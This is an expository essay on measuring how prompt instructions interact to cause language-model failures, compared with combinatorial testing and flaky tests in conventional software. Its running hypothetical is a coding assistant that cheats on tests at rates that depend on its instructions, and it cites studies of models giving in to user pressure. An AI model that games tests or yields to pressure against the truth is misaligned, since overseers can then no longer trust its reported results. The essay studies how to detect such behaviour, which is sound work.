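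When the goal is prediction, the choice of scale is an empirical question. A company with 20 optional instructions has more than a million possible system prompts and can test only a few, so it needs whichever scale best predicts the rates for the rest. Log-odds have the advantage of never predicting an impossible rate. If a third instruction also raised the cheating rate from 2% to 10% on its own, the predicted rate with all three would be 26% using percentage points and 77% using log-odds, but 250% using risk ratios.

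### The scales that prompt researchers use

Researchers who study combinations of instructions haven't agreed on a scale for measuring interactions. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, used percentage points. They gave five OpenAI models 164 Python problems under 27 prompts combining three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. For each prompt with all three kinds of constraint, they added the constraints' separate effects to the baseline pass rate and compared the sum with the actual pass rate.

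Their largest interaction came from GPT-4o-mini when it had to act as an expert programmer, treat the task as important and put its answer in JSON, a structured data format. The published figures are detailed enough to repeat the calculation in log-odds:

| Prompt | Problems solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 121 | 73.8% |
| JSON only | 130 | 79.3% |
| Expert persona only | 117 | 71.3% |
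| Moderate urgency only | 135 | 82.3% |
| All three, predicted in percentage points | 140 | 85.4% |
| All three, predicted in log-odds | 139 | 84.8% |
| All three, observed | 120 | 73.2% |

The shortfall is 12.2 points with the original method and 11.7 with log-odds. The choice of scale makes little difference here because the pass rates are fairly close together.

The model solved 120 problems with all three constraints and 121 with none, so the shortfall that Jadhav and colleagues describe as degradation is the loss of the improvements that JSON and urgency had each produced separately. The no-constraint baseline also enters the prediction four times, once as the starting point and once in each of the three separate effects. If it were 2 points too low, the prediction would be 4 points too high. All eight triple combinations fell short of their predictions for this model, but they aren't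 independent confirmations, because all eight predictions used the same baseline. The paper's significance tests compare pairs of prompts and don't test the interaction itself.

For the reasoning model o3-mini, adding the constraints' effects in percentage points gives an impossible pass rate. The model solved 59.8% of the problems without constraints, and each constraint alone added 20 to 30 points, so three such effects would bring the pass rate to at least 119.8%. The researchers left o3-mini out of their analysis of interactions.

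*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) used log-odds. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong answer, and recorded whether the model adopted that answer. The system prompt put either truth or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could also contain any of four kinds of pressure: orders, insults, approval that depended on the answer, and a demand to accept the user's version of reality.

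For the open model Qwen3-32B, the effects of the system prompt and the pressures were nearly additive in log-odds. The satisfaction prompt multiplied the odds of giving in by about 5, and the demand about reality multiplied them by about 3.5. If the model gave in 5% of the time with neither, it would give in about 21% of the time with the satisfaction prompt, 16% with the demand and 48% with both. Adding percentage points would predict only 32% for both. Jadhav and colleagues would therefore have found an interaction of about 17 points with their method, while An and colleagues, using log-odds, found almost none.

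Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a crossover. According to the fitted coefficients, the demand about reality multiplied the model's odds of giving in by about 3.6 under the truth prompt and by 0.4 under the satisfaction prompt. Because the demand raised the odds in one case and lowered them in the other, no choice of scale can remove this interaction. Its practical effect can't be judged from the coefficients alone, because that also depends on the starting rate.

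In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) put correct and incorrect examples of arithmetic before the question "3+2=". They divided the probability of the answer 5 by its probability when the model saw only the question. Dividing every probability by the same number doesn't affect whether effects add up, so this is the percentage-point scale in different units. For outcomes recorded as right or wrong, their framework uses logistic regression and therefore log-odds, so the definition of an interaction depends on how the tester recorded the result.

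They found that two incorrect examples usually did less damage together than the sum of their separate effects. Part of this may come from measuring in percentage points, because below 50%, equal steps down in log-odds produce smaller and smaller drops in probability.

### Causes that need both factors

Epidemiologists have connected statistical interactions with the kind software testers look for. They start from Kenneth Rothman's 1976 model, in which a disease occurs whenever all the parts of some "sufficient cause" are present. Smoking can be part of a sufficient cause without giving every smoker cancer, because the other parts might include a gene or an exposure that most smokers lack.

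VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, define a minimal sufficient cause as a set of conditions that guarantees the outcome but no longer does if any condition is dropped. They note that digital circuit designers call this a prime implicant. It is the same idea as a minimal triggering combination. The main difference is that a minimal sufficient cause may guarantee the outcome for only some individuals, whereas a tester usually studies one program.

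Their definition of an interaction is stricter. Two factors have a sufficient-cause interaction only if every list of sufficient causes that could account for the outcomes includes a cause containing both factors. In the backup program with two faults, compression and the schedule formed a minimal triggering combination only because one fault or the other always occurred. The two faults' own triggers account for every failure without that combination, so compression and the schedule have no sufficient-cause interaction.

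Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without a factor at the same time, so they have to work from overall rates. Counting is enough to derive a useful bound. Suppose a proportion *p*₁₁ of cases fail when both factors are present. At most *p*₁₀ of all cases also fail with only the first factor, and at most *p*₀₁ with only the second. Removing both groups leaves at least

*p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁

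of all cases that fail with both factors but with neither one alone. If this number is positive, some cases must need the two factors together.

If the cheating assistant's joint rate is 37.7%, there is no interaction in log-odds, and the bound is 37.7 − 10 − 10, or 17.7%. If the joint rate were 30%, the bound would be 10%. At 18%, where there is no interaction in percentage points, the bound is −2%, which is no use to the tester.

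A case that fails with both factors and with neither alone could also fail when both are absent. Subtracting the 2% baseline as well excludes such cases and leaves 15.7%. If the factors never prevent a failure, however, any case that fails at baseline also fails with each factor alone. The calculation above then subtracted those cases twice, so adding the 2% back gives 19.7%, which is the statistician's interaction in percentage points. Under this condition, a positive interaction on that scale shows that some cases need both factors to fail.

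Earlier tests for sufficient-cause interactions relied on that assumption. VanderWeele and Robins (2008) derived conditions that don't need it in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*. The assumption would be risky for prompts. In the coding experiment, the published statistics imply that adding the expert persona and moderate urgency to the JSON instruction made GPT-4o-mini fail 18 problems it had previously solved, but also solve 8 it had failed.

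The bound gets weaker as the number of factors grows. With three factors, it subtracts the rates for all three pairs from the rate for all three factors together. VanderWeele and Richardson use data on bladder cancer, smoking and two genetic variants. The odds of cancer with all three factors were 6.3 times the odds with none, while the three pairs had odds ratios of 3.4, 2.6 and 1.3. For a rare disease, odds ratios are close to risk ratios, so the bound is about 6.3 − (3.4 + 2.6 + 1.3) = −1.0 times the baseline risk. A negative bound doesn't establish that anyone needed all three factors to get cancer, but it doesn't rule that out.

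Stronger assumptions can produce a higher minimum. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* gives a formula that would raise the assistant's minimum from 17.7% to 23.1%. A tester would first need a reason to believe that assumption holds for language models.

### Treating each random seed as a program

The bound concerns cases that either fail or pass under each combination of factors. A language model's output can vary between runs because it depends on a random number generator, which starts from a value called a seed. If the seed, model, prompt and arithmetic are all the same, so is the output. With a fixed seed, the model therefore behaves much like an ordinary program, which either always fails or always passes on a given prompt. The failure rate for one task is the share of seeds for which the model fails.

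If the cheating assistant ran one task with the same 10,000 seeds under all four prompts, it might cheat on 200 seeds with neither instruction, 1,000 with each instruction alone and 3,769 with both. At least 1,769 seeds would then lead to cheating with both instructions but with neither alone. For those seeds, the two instructions are a minimal triggering combination in the tester's sense. Across all 10,000 seeds, though, the instructions don't interact on the log-odds scale.

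Both can be true when the outcome depends on one token. Suppose each seed produces a random number between 0 and 1, and the assistant cheats if that number is below its cheating rate. If the number is below 0.02, the assistant cheats under any prompt. If it is between 0.02 and 0.10, the assistant cheats only when given at least one of the instructions. If it is between 0.10 and 0.377, the assistant cheats only when given both, because neither instruction alone raises the rate far enough. For the 27.7% of seeds in this last range, the two instructions together are a definite trigger, even though the probability of cheating rises smoothly.

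The trouble is that 27.7% is higher than the guaranteed 17.7%, and the extra ten points come entirely from an assumption about how a seed's result under one prompt relates to its result under another. Other assumptions fit the same four failure rates equally well:

| How results match up across prompts | Seeds that cheat with both instructions but with neither alone |
|---|---|
| Different seeds cheat under each single instruction, and all of them also cheat with both | 17.7% |
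| Every prompt compares the same random number with its own cheating rate | 27.7% |
| Each seed's results under different prompts are independent | 30.5% |
| No seed that cheats under a single instruction also cheats with both | 37.7% |

The essay *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* makes a similar point about a cause and an effect that can each take two values. Suppose a model fails half the time whether or not it gets an instruction. Two explanations fit these failure rates equally well. The instruction may make no difference, because half the seeds fail with or without it and the other half never fail. Or it may change the outcome for every seed, causing failure for half of them and preventing it for the rest.

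A tester could try to decide whether two instructions interact by running every prompt with the same seeds, but the result would depend partly on the sampling software. One routine lays the possible tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one a random number lands on. Another adds random noise to each token's score and picks the highest total. With the right kind of noise, both routines choose every token with the same probability, but they can differ in which token from one prompt is paired with which token from another. In a long answer, the pairing soon loses its meaning because once two prompts lead to different words, the fiftieth random number applies to a different sentence in each.

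Matching seeds does no harm if the conclusions don't depend on the match. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models responded to a fact that made an action unsafe, using three matched seeds in each of four prompt versions. They averaged the results over the seeds before comparing versions, and measured interactions in percentage points. Their results therefore describe how the rates changed, not how a particular run would have gone under another prompt.

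The minimum of 17.7% holds for every way of matching up the seeds, and it doesn't require treating each seed as a separate program. VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic counterfactuals and stochastic sufficient causes*, proved that the conditions for detecting a sufficient-cause interaction still work when each individual's outcome is random.

Testers can learn more than the minimum by using tasks instead of seeds as the cases, since a task stays the same whatever instructions accompany it. Jadhav and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same 164 problems every time and ran it at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness. With data like theirs, a tester can count the problems that the model fails when given both instructions but solves when given either one alone.

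## Is there still a smallest combination that triggers the failure?

Testers can keep the idea of a triggering combination if they first choose a tolerance, the failure rate above which they will call a configuration failing. A configuration specifies whether each instruction is present or absent. With a tolerance of 10%, a configuration fails if the assistant cheats in 12% of runs and passes if it cheats in 5%. Every configuration then either passes or fails, so the definition of a minimal triggering combination applies again. But changing the tolerance can change which combinations meet that definition, even if the assistant stays the same.

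### Three instructions and one task

A hypothetical coding assistant has three optional instructions. A is to finish quickly, B is to pass every test, and C, a safety instruction, is to stop if a test is flawed. A tester gives the assistant the same task thousands of times under each of the eight combinations of instructions. With no instructions, the log-odds of cheating are −4. A and B each add 2 and C subtracts 3, whichever other instructions are present, so there is no statistical interaction in log-odds.

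| Instructions present | Log-odds | Failure rate on this task |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 1.8% |
| A or B | −2 | 11.9% |
| A and B | 0 | 50% |
| C | −7 | 0.09% |
| C with A or B | −5 | 0.67% |
| A, B and C | −3 | 4.7% |

With a tolerance of 40%, the only failing configuration is A and B without C. Adding C would lower the rate to 4.7%, and removing A or B would lower it to 11.9%. The trigger therefore needs A present, B present and C absent.

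With a tolerance of 10%, the assistant fails if it has A without C, whether or not it has B, and if it has B without C, whether or not it has A. These are two separate triggers with two settings each. A with B is not a trigger, because the assistant passes when it has all three instructions.

A quicker way to find the triggers at any tolerance is to start from the safest configuration, C alone, which has log-odds of −7. Adding A or B raises the log-odds by 2 each, and removing C raises them by 3. A combination is triggering if its own settings raise the log-odds past those of the tolerance, because any other change from the safest configuration can only raise them further. A 40% failure rate has log-odds of −0.4, which is 6.6 above the safest configuration, so passing it takes all three changes. For 10% the gap is 4.8, so removing C and adding either A or B is enough, but adding both A and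 B is not. For 1% the gap is 2.4, so either removing C or adding both A and B is enough. For 60% the gap is 7.4, and no combination is triggering because all three changes together add only 7.

| Tolerance | Minimal triggering combinations | Interaction number |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | None | None |
| 11.9% to 50% | A and B with C absent | 3 |
| 4.7% to 11.9% | A with C absent; B with C absent | 2 |
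| 1.8% to 4.7% | A with C absent; B with C absent; A with B | 2 |
| 0.67% to 1.8% | C absent; A with B | 1 and 2 |
| 0.09% to 0.67% | A; B; C absent | 1 |
| Below 0.09% | Every configuration fails | 0 |

The interaction number therefore depends on the tolerance as well as the assistant. Two teams with different tolerances could test the same assistant on the same task and correctly report different results. One could report a single trigger with three settings, while the other reported that leaving out the safety instruction was enough. If the first team then looked for something in the model that connected all three instructions, it might find nothing, because the trigger comes from applying a cutoff to a simple sum.

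Small effects can produce very long triggers. Suppose an assistant's log-odds of failure start at −7, and each of 20 optional instructions adds 0.5. With a tolerance of 10%, the assistant fails when any ten of them are present, but not with fewer. That makes 184,756 minimal triggering combinations, each with an interaction number of ten. A failure with a high interaction number is usually hard to find, but this one is easy to find because 59% of all configurations have at least ten instructions present. In an ordinary program with 20 on/off options and a single trigger of ten settings, only one configuration in 1,024 would fail.

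### Which assumptions still hold

Several parts of the formal fault model still hold once the tester has fixed a tolerance. If any configuration exceeds that tolerance, there must be at least one minimal triggering combination, for the same reason as in a conventional program. Adding a setting to a triggering combination still gives a triggering combination. The guarantee of a covering array also holds, as long as no minimal trigger has more settings than the array's strength.

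However, the premise that triggers are short rests on decades of bug reports from conventional software, and that evidence does not carry over to language models. The length of a language model's trigger depends on the tolerance, so a record collected at one tolerance is weak evidence about trigger length at another.

Two different arrays of four tests cover every pair of settings for the three instructions. One uses the configurations with an even number of instructions (none, A with B, A with C, and B with C), including the one that fails half the time. The other uses the configurations with an odd number (A, B, C, and all three), where the highest failure rate is 11.9%. With a tolerance of 40%, the second array passes and the tester misses the failure. With a tolerance of 10%, either array would reveal a problem.

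Other assumptions hold only approximately for language models. A 20-minute setting on a microwave oven always means 20 minutes, but there are many ways to tell an assistant to finish quickly, and some may have more effect than others. Testers already group numbers into classes and try one from each, and they can do the same with sentences. This may often work well, since rephrasing alone made little difference in the simulated workplaces of Järviniemi and colleagues.

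The oracle is also less reliable when another language model judges the results. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of good answers, an assistant that never fails will appear to fail 2% of the time. A 1% tolerance is then useless unless the tester corrects for the judge's mistakes.

The assumption that fails outright is that a single run shows whether a configuration passes.

### When one pass proves little

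Ji and colleagues rule out every combination that appears in a passing test. This is safe only if the program would pass the same test again. With the coding assistant and a tolerance of 40%, a single run of A and B without C has an even chance of passing. If it passed, a tester using this method would rule out the only trigger.

In a conventional program, a passing test rules out every combination of settings it contains, while a failing test leaves many possible causes. When a language model's failure rates are low, a failure can be more informative than a pass. Suppose a tester doesn't know whether a configuration fails 1.8% or 11.9% of the time. A pass is likely at either rate, so it lowers the odds of the higher rate by only about 10%, while a failure multiplies those odds by 6.6.

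The tester therefore needs many runs of each configuration to rule anything out. If the true failure rate were 40%, six runs would all be clean less than 5% of the time. The same level of confidence takes 29 clean runs for a rate of 10% and 299 for a rate of 1%. Configurations with failure rates close to the tolerance need far more runs. A tester would need about 2,200 runs to have a 90% chance of showing that a rate of 11.9% is above 10%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

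*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) deals with this by adding a third result, "inconclusive". The method calculates a range of plausible pass rates from repeated runs. A test passes if the whole range is at or above a chosen threshold, fails if the whole range is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the assistant passes 90% of its runs. The result is inconclusive after 100 runs but a pass after 200. Bhardwaj also uses a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and reports that it reduced the number of runs by 78%.

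Elimination can then work much as before, except that an inconclusive result rules out nothing. But if each of 20 configurations had a 5% chance of a wrong result, there would be a 64% chance of at least one mistake, and one false pass could eliminate the real trigger. Redundant tests protect against occasional errors, but they help little if a faulty configuration passes 88% of the time.

A combination that is correctly ruled out as a trigger can still make failures much more likely. With a tolerance of 10%, the configuration with all three instructions passes, which rules out A with B as a trigger. But when C is present, adding A and B raises the failure rate from 0.09% to 4.7%, roughly a 50-fold increase.

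### Covering combinations compared with searching for failures

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) compared combinatorial testing with a search that learns from its results in *STELLAR*. They described each test by features such as its topic, its politeness and how many words were missing, and a language model turned each set of features into a prompt. One study looked for unsafe answers from six language models. The other tested two in-car assistants, one of them from BMW, that recommend places to visit. This second study had 13 features and more than 11 million combinations.

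The search began with 20 random combinations. Another language model scored the responses, and the algorithm mixed and altered the combinations that had produced the worst responses, then repeated this for two or three hours. The researchers compared the search with random testing and with a combinatorial method that covers combinations of four features. In the safety study, they also compared it with *ASTRAL* (2025), which covers combinations of safety topic, writing style and persuasion technique.

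The search found an average of 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods, and up to 4.3 times as many. In the safety study, the four-way method did about as well as random testing, and *ASTRAL* beat both on only two of the six models.

A covering array is most useful when failures are rare and a tester must not miss one. In the safety study, 27% to 80% of the search's tests failed, depending on the model. The best alternative's failure rate was a little under half as high on average, so finding a failure didn't require guaranteed coverage.

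The success of the search also suggests that these failures are graded, because the algorithm can make progress only if combinations that do fairly badly resemble those that fail. The microwave oven works perfectly on High for ten minutes, so that result would not help a search find the failure. But the search's success is evidence about the quality of responses, and only indirectly about failure rates. In the in-car study, a response counted as a failure if either of two quality scores fell below 0.75, so the number of failures also depended on that cutoff.

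A method can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters and checked how many clusters each method reached. On four of the six models in the safety study, the four-way method reached more clusters than the search did. On one of those models, it reached 89% of the clusters and the search reached 79%. Random testing did at least as well as the four-way method on all four. On GPT-5, the hardest model to make fail, the search was slightly ahead. The search is good at finding many failures quickly, but it may keep finding the same few problems.

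Covering arrays did better than random testing in a study of failures that remain after a set of tests passes. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models questions about photographs. They altered the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, which made 400 combinations per question. They ran all of them, so they could work out what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

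Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family each answered some questions correctly both without alterations and with each of the 40 single alterations. The models got 26% to 29% of these questions wrong under at least one combination of alterations, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. Of the questions they answered correctly under all 25 combinations at maximum strength, they got 11% to 14% wrong under a weaker combination.

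In one case, a slight blur and a few misread letters changed the answer from "black", which was correct, to "brown" only when combined. The same question passed every test at maximum strength. This can happen partly because each strength altered the letters in different places.

These models always picked the most probable token, so the results were fairly repeatable. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, and fewer than 1% of comparable passes turned into failures. For a single question, a failing combination is therefore close to a trigger in the traditional sense. It can involve four settings: the type and strength of the image alteration and of the text alteration, so an array that covers only pairs of those settings can miss it.

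The researchers compared different ways to choose 25 combinations for each question. This table gives the share of vulnerable questions that each method found:

| How the tester chooses 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering every pair of settings | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Using failures from other models | 80% | 80% |

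The last method works because different models tend to fail under similar combinations, but it requires someone to have tested the other models thoroughly first.

Averages across questions can hide these failures. The most harmful pair of alterations for Qwen2.5-VL was blur with typing errors from neighboring keys. The model failed in 4% of the cases where it had passed with each alteration alone. If a tester tolerated an average failure rate of 5%, no pair of alteration types would count as failing, yet 29% of the selected questions had a combination that failed. A tester therefore has to decide which inputs a failure rate should cover as well as how high it may be.

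### What a tester could report instead

One alternative is to report an effect size, which measures how much an instruction changes the failure rate. In the three-instruction example, A always multiplies the odds of cheating by 7.4, and calculating this doesn't require a tolerance. Bhardwaj lists this odds ratio along with the difference in percentage points and Cohen's *h*, which is the difference between the two values of 2·arcsin(√*p*).

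| What A changes | Difference | Odds ratio | Cohen's *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| With C present: 0.09% to 0.67% | 0.6 points | 7.4 | 0.10 (small) |
| No other instructions: 1.8% to 11.9% | 10 points | 7.4 | 0.44 (medium) |
| With B present: 11.9% to 50% | 38 points | 7.4 | 0.87 (large) |

Only the odds ratio stays the same, because the example assumes that effects add in log-odds. If an instruction raises the odds in one context and lowers them in another, as one kind of pressure did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, no single effect size can describe it.

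Another option is to predict the failure rate of every configuration, including untested ones. The four tests that missed the 50% failure rate (A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together) have log-odds of failure of −2, −2, −7 and −3. If the effects are additive, the only formula that fits these numbers starts at −4, adds 2 for A, adds 2 for B and subtracts 3 for C. Using only those four tests, it correctly predicts a 50% failure rate for A with B. But the tester would need an accurate failure rate for C alone, which fails only about once in 1,100 runs. If the estimate were twice the true rate, the predicted 50% would drop to 41%.

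In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on four image models and one text model. They ran all the tests that had one or two alterations, then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the models' accuracy with three or four. Their predictions of average accuracy were off by less than 7% overall, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs than testing everything. But for the most severe combinations of three alterations, the error on one model reached about 11 percentage points, which is too large to show whether a failure rate is below 10%. They also warn that the predictions can be wrong when three alterations together have an effect that tests of one or two don't reveal, and they suggest running a few tests with three.

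A prediction can also account for differences between tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, compares plain averages with generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that can include a separate term for each test question. Such a model can estimate each question's difficulty and how much of the variation comes from different sources. A tester could use one to predict the failure rate for a particular task and configuration, which an average across tasks can't do.

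Finally, a tester could report the worst context found. For the coding assistant, that would be the context with A and B present and C absent, where it fails 50% of the time. This result is useful to someone who wants to know how badly the assistant might behave, and a search like the one by Sorokin and colleagues is well suited to finding it. But the search may miss an even worse context.

The highest observed rate is also likely to be partly luck. Suppose 100 configurations all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the tester runs each one ten times. There is a 72% chance that at least one will fail four or more times, an observed rate of at least 40%. The tester should run the worst configuration again and report the rate from the new runs alone.

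## Where does the contrast blur?

Some conventional programs crash on one run and work on the next with the same inputs. Some language models change their behavior almost completely when one particular phrase appears, rather than by degrees. Language models also run on conventional software, and users can mistake a fault in that software for a change in the model.

### Bohrbugs, Mandelbugs and Heisenbugs

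Besides calling faults solid or elusive, engineers sort them into Bohrbugs and Mandelbugs. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) uses the name Bohrbug, after Niels Bohr's orderly model of the atom, for a fault that causes a failure every time under well-defined conditions, even if nobody yet knows them. The microwave oven's undersized memory cell is a Bohrbug. A Mandelbug, named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, causes failures that seem chaotic. The failure may come long after the fault has done its damage, or depend on the rest of the computer, such as what other programs are running. Heisenbugs are Mandelbugs that vanish or change when someone investigates them. For example, a debugging tool may slow a program just enough to prevent the failure.

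A Mandelbug need not involve any randomness. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot missile-defense system in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The system counted time in tenths of a second, and converting the count to seconds introduced a tiny error that grew the longer the system ran. After 100 hours, the error was about a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than 500 meters. The time since the last restart was in effect a setting, but a tester would not think to list it as an input.

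*An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) classified 520 faults found in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. Of these, 61.4% were clearly Bohrbugs and 36.5% were Mandelbugs. *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study* (Chillarege, 2011) estimated that Mandelbugs made up roughly 20% to 40% of the bugs in a product already in use. Both figures cover only identified faults, and Mandelbugs are harder to identify, so their true share may be higher.

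Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) report in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* that Mandelbugs also tend to need more conditions than Bohrbugs. They conclude that combinatorial testing can still find Mandelbugs, as long as the indirect factors are present during testing. That requirement is hard to meet. A tester could cover every pair of buttons on a Patriot console in an afternoon and still miss a fault that appears only after 100 hours of operation.

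### Tests that pass and fail on the same code

Programmers usually see irregular failures in flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) cites reports from Google that 16% of its tests are flaky to some degree and that 84% of changes from pass to fail involve a flaky test. A newly failing test is therefore weak evidence that someone has just broken the code.

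In Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020), the company's engineers go further. They looked for large tests that never behaved unreliably and found none, so they stopped asking whether a test is flaky and began to estimate how flaky it is. Their model gives each test two numbers. One is the probability *b* that the code or the outside services are in a bad state, in which case the test always fails. The other is the probability *f* that the test fails even though everything is in a good state. If engineers retry a failing test once, and *b* is 5% and *f* is 10%, the possible results are:

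| Result | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Passes at once | (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) | 85.5% |
| Fails, then passes | (1 − *b*)*f*(1 − *f*) | 8.6% |
| Fails twice | *b* + (1 − *b*)*f*² | 6.0% |

The probability of a bad state is only about 34% after one failure, but 84% after two. The two numbers separate differences between cases from chance within a case, as repeated runs of o3 on each programming task would. Facebook estimates them from the results of its tests in everyday use.

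Flaky failures can also be too rare to catch in a practical number of reruns. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that a test with a failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs. At one in 10,000, the chance is still under 10% after 1,000 runs. Researchers studying SAP HANA, a large commercial database system, found that most of its larger tests were somewhat flaky if repeated often enough. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024) therefore measures each test's failure rate instead of sorting tests into flaky and reliable ones.

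Testing flaky software resembles testing a language model, but rerunning failed tests, a common remedy for flakiness, would be a bad idea for the model. When a test fails at SAP HANA, the system runs it three more times to avoid blocking a good change. Suppose a tester applied the same policy to a coding assistant that cheats in 30% of runs, and accepted it if any of the four runs was honest. The assistant would pass 99.2% of the time. Software engineers can discard an irregular failure because they assume it is weak evidence about the code they want to check, but the assistant's tester is trying to measure how often such failures happen.

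In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing the pass rule to fit the requirement. A test of a strict requirement, such as producing valid JSON, should pass only if every run meets it, while a test of a softer one, such as politeness, could pass if most runs do. Under the strict rule, the assistant that cheats in 30% of runs would pass a four-run test only 24% of the time.

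### Finding the missing condition

An irregular failure often becomes regular once someone finds an overlooked condition that triggers it. Rafi, Sumon and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures*, describe a test from a widely used Java library. The test saves the same empty file in two ways and checks that the results match. Each file includes the current time, to the nearest second, so the test passes if both saves happen within the same second and fails otherwise. When the researchers added a two-second delay between the saves, the test failed every time. The developers fixed the test by comparing only the first line, which doesn't include the time, and checking that the two files have the same number of lines.

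Rafi and colleagues' dataset holds 1,115 flaky tests. Besides timing, the causes include test order, leftovers from an earlier run, and programmers' assumptions about details that the language doesn't guarantee. For the causes other than timing, the researchers' scripts reproduce the failure deterministically. But we can't tell from the dataset how many flaky tests have such clear causes, because it includes only tests whose failures the researchers could reproduce.

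In *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026) ran a test that waits for a second and fails if the program's timer is off by more than 10 milliseconds. It passed all 100 runs on a lightly loaded computer, but failed 6 times in 100 when they deliberately overloaded the processor. The load changed the probability of failure without determining the result, much as an instruction does for a language model. A complete record of what the processor was doing, which nobody keeps, might explain the six failures.

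That test was an exception. Researchers ran 137 tests that earlier studies had found to be flaky, 100 times with the extra load and 100 times without. Only 37.2% gave mixed results with the load and 35.8% without it, a difference well within chance. Most of the tests whose flakiness didn't reproduce gave the same result in every run, so a test can be flaky on one computer and consistent on another.

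Tests that fail because of a shared hidden condition should tend to fail together, and many flaky tests do. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) analyzed 10,000 runs of the tests for 24 Java projects and found that 75% of the 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters that failed at the same times. Such clusters would be very unlikely if each test failed independently.

Some conventional programs are random on purpose, however. Network connections and randomness were the main causes of the flaky tests that Leal and colleagues reproduced. This overstates the role of randomness in general, because they had left out tests that depend on running order, which account for 59% of flaky tests in Python. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) sorted 559 reports of flaky tests at SAP HANA by cause. Concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and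 may finish in an unexpected order, was the most common cause, with 130 reports, while deliberate randomness accounted for only four.

### Options with graded effects

Even a program with no randomness can respond to its settings by degrees if the outcome is a quantity, such as how long it takes to run. To describe this, Siegmund and colleagues developed performance-influence models in 2015, which give each option a numeric effect and add terms for interactions between options. On programs with up to 10³¹ configurations, the models used a few dozen terms for single options and about a dozen for interactions, and their predictions were off by 19% on average.

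*On Debugging the Performance of Configurable Software Systems* (2022) gives a model for Berkeley DB, a database program:

time in seconds = 4.6 + 54.7·Duplicates·Transactions + 8.9·Evict + 3.5·Temporary.

Each option is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. Duplicates and Transactions have no effect alone, because the product is 0 unless both are on, but together they add almost 55 seconds. That is very close to the microwave oven's pair of settings. The other two options simply add to the time. If a tester sets a limit on the acceptable time, the minimal triggering combinations depend on that limit:

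| Longest acceptable time | Minimal triggering combinations |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Evict; Duplicates with Transactions |
| 30 seconds | Duplicates with Transactions |
| 65 seconds | Duplicates with Transactions and Evict |
| 70 seconds | All four options |

The triggering combination for the coding assistant with three instructions likewise depended on the tester's tolerance. So this dependence on a cutoff appears whenever someone divides a graded outcome into passes and failures, even if the system isn't a language model and the outcome isn't a probability.

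Most interactions are less clear-cut than the one in Berkeley DB. In an example from *White-Box Analysis over Machine Learning* (2021), a program's running time is 8 + 15A + 10C + 3AB + 30AC. Option A adds 15 alone and C adds 10, but together they add 55. Option B adds nothing unless A is on. The formula describes one workload on one computer, and an option's effect may change with the data. *The Interaction between Inputs and Configurations fed to Software Systems* (2021) notes that the best configuration for one input may not be the best for another. The effect of the strict wording on GPT-5 likewise varied between sets of programming tasks.

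But the two kinds of gradation differ in practice. A database configuration that takes 59 seconds today will take about 59 seconds tomorrow, so with a 30-second limit it fails on practically every run. An assistant that fails 59% of the time still passes about two runs in five.

### Arrays that tolerate a wrong result

Combinatorial tests can be designed to tolerate a few irregular results. A locating array ensures that any two possible faults produce different patterns of failures, but the patterns may differ in only one test. If that test gives the wrong result, the tester blames the wrong combination. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* therefore requires the patterns to differ in at least λ tests. With λ = 3, the observed pattern is still closer to the true fault's pattern than to any other fault's after one wrong result, and with λ = 5 the same is true after two.

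The smallest possible arrays have little of this protection. The paper includes an array of seven tests that covers every pair of settings for 15 on/off options, but 165 of the 420 pairs appear in only one test. Adding redundancy takes more tests, and designing the array also takes a lot of computation. Twenty options with three values each have 1,710 pairs of settings. If up to two of those pairs might be faulty at once, a straightforward algorithm has to compare more than a trillion pairs of possible explanations.

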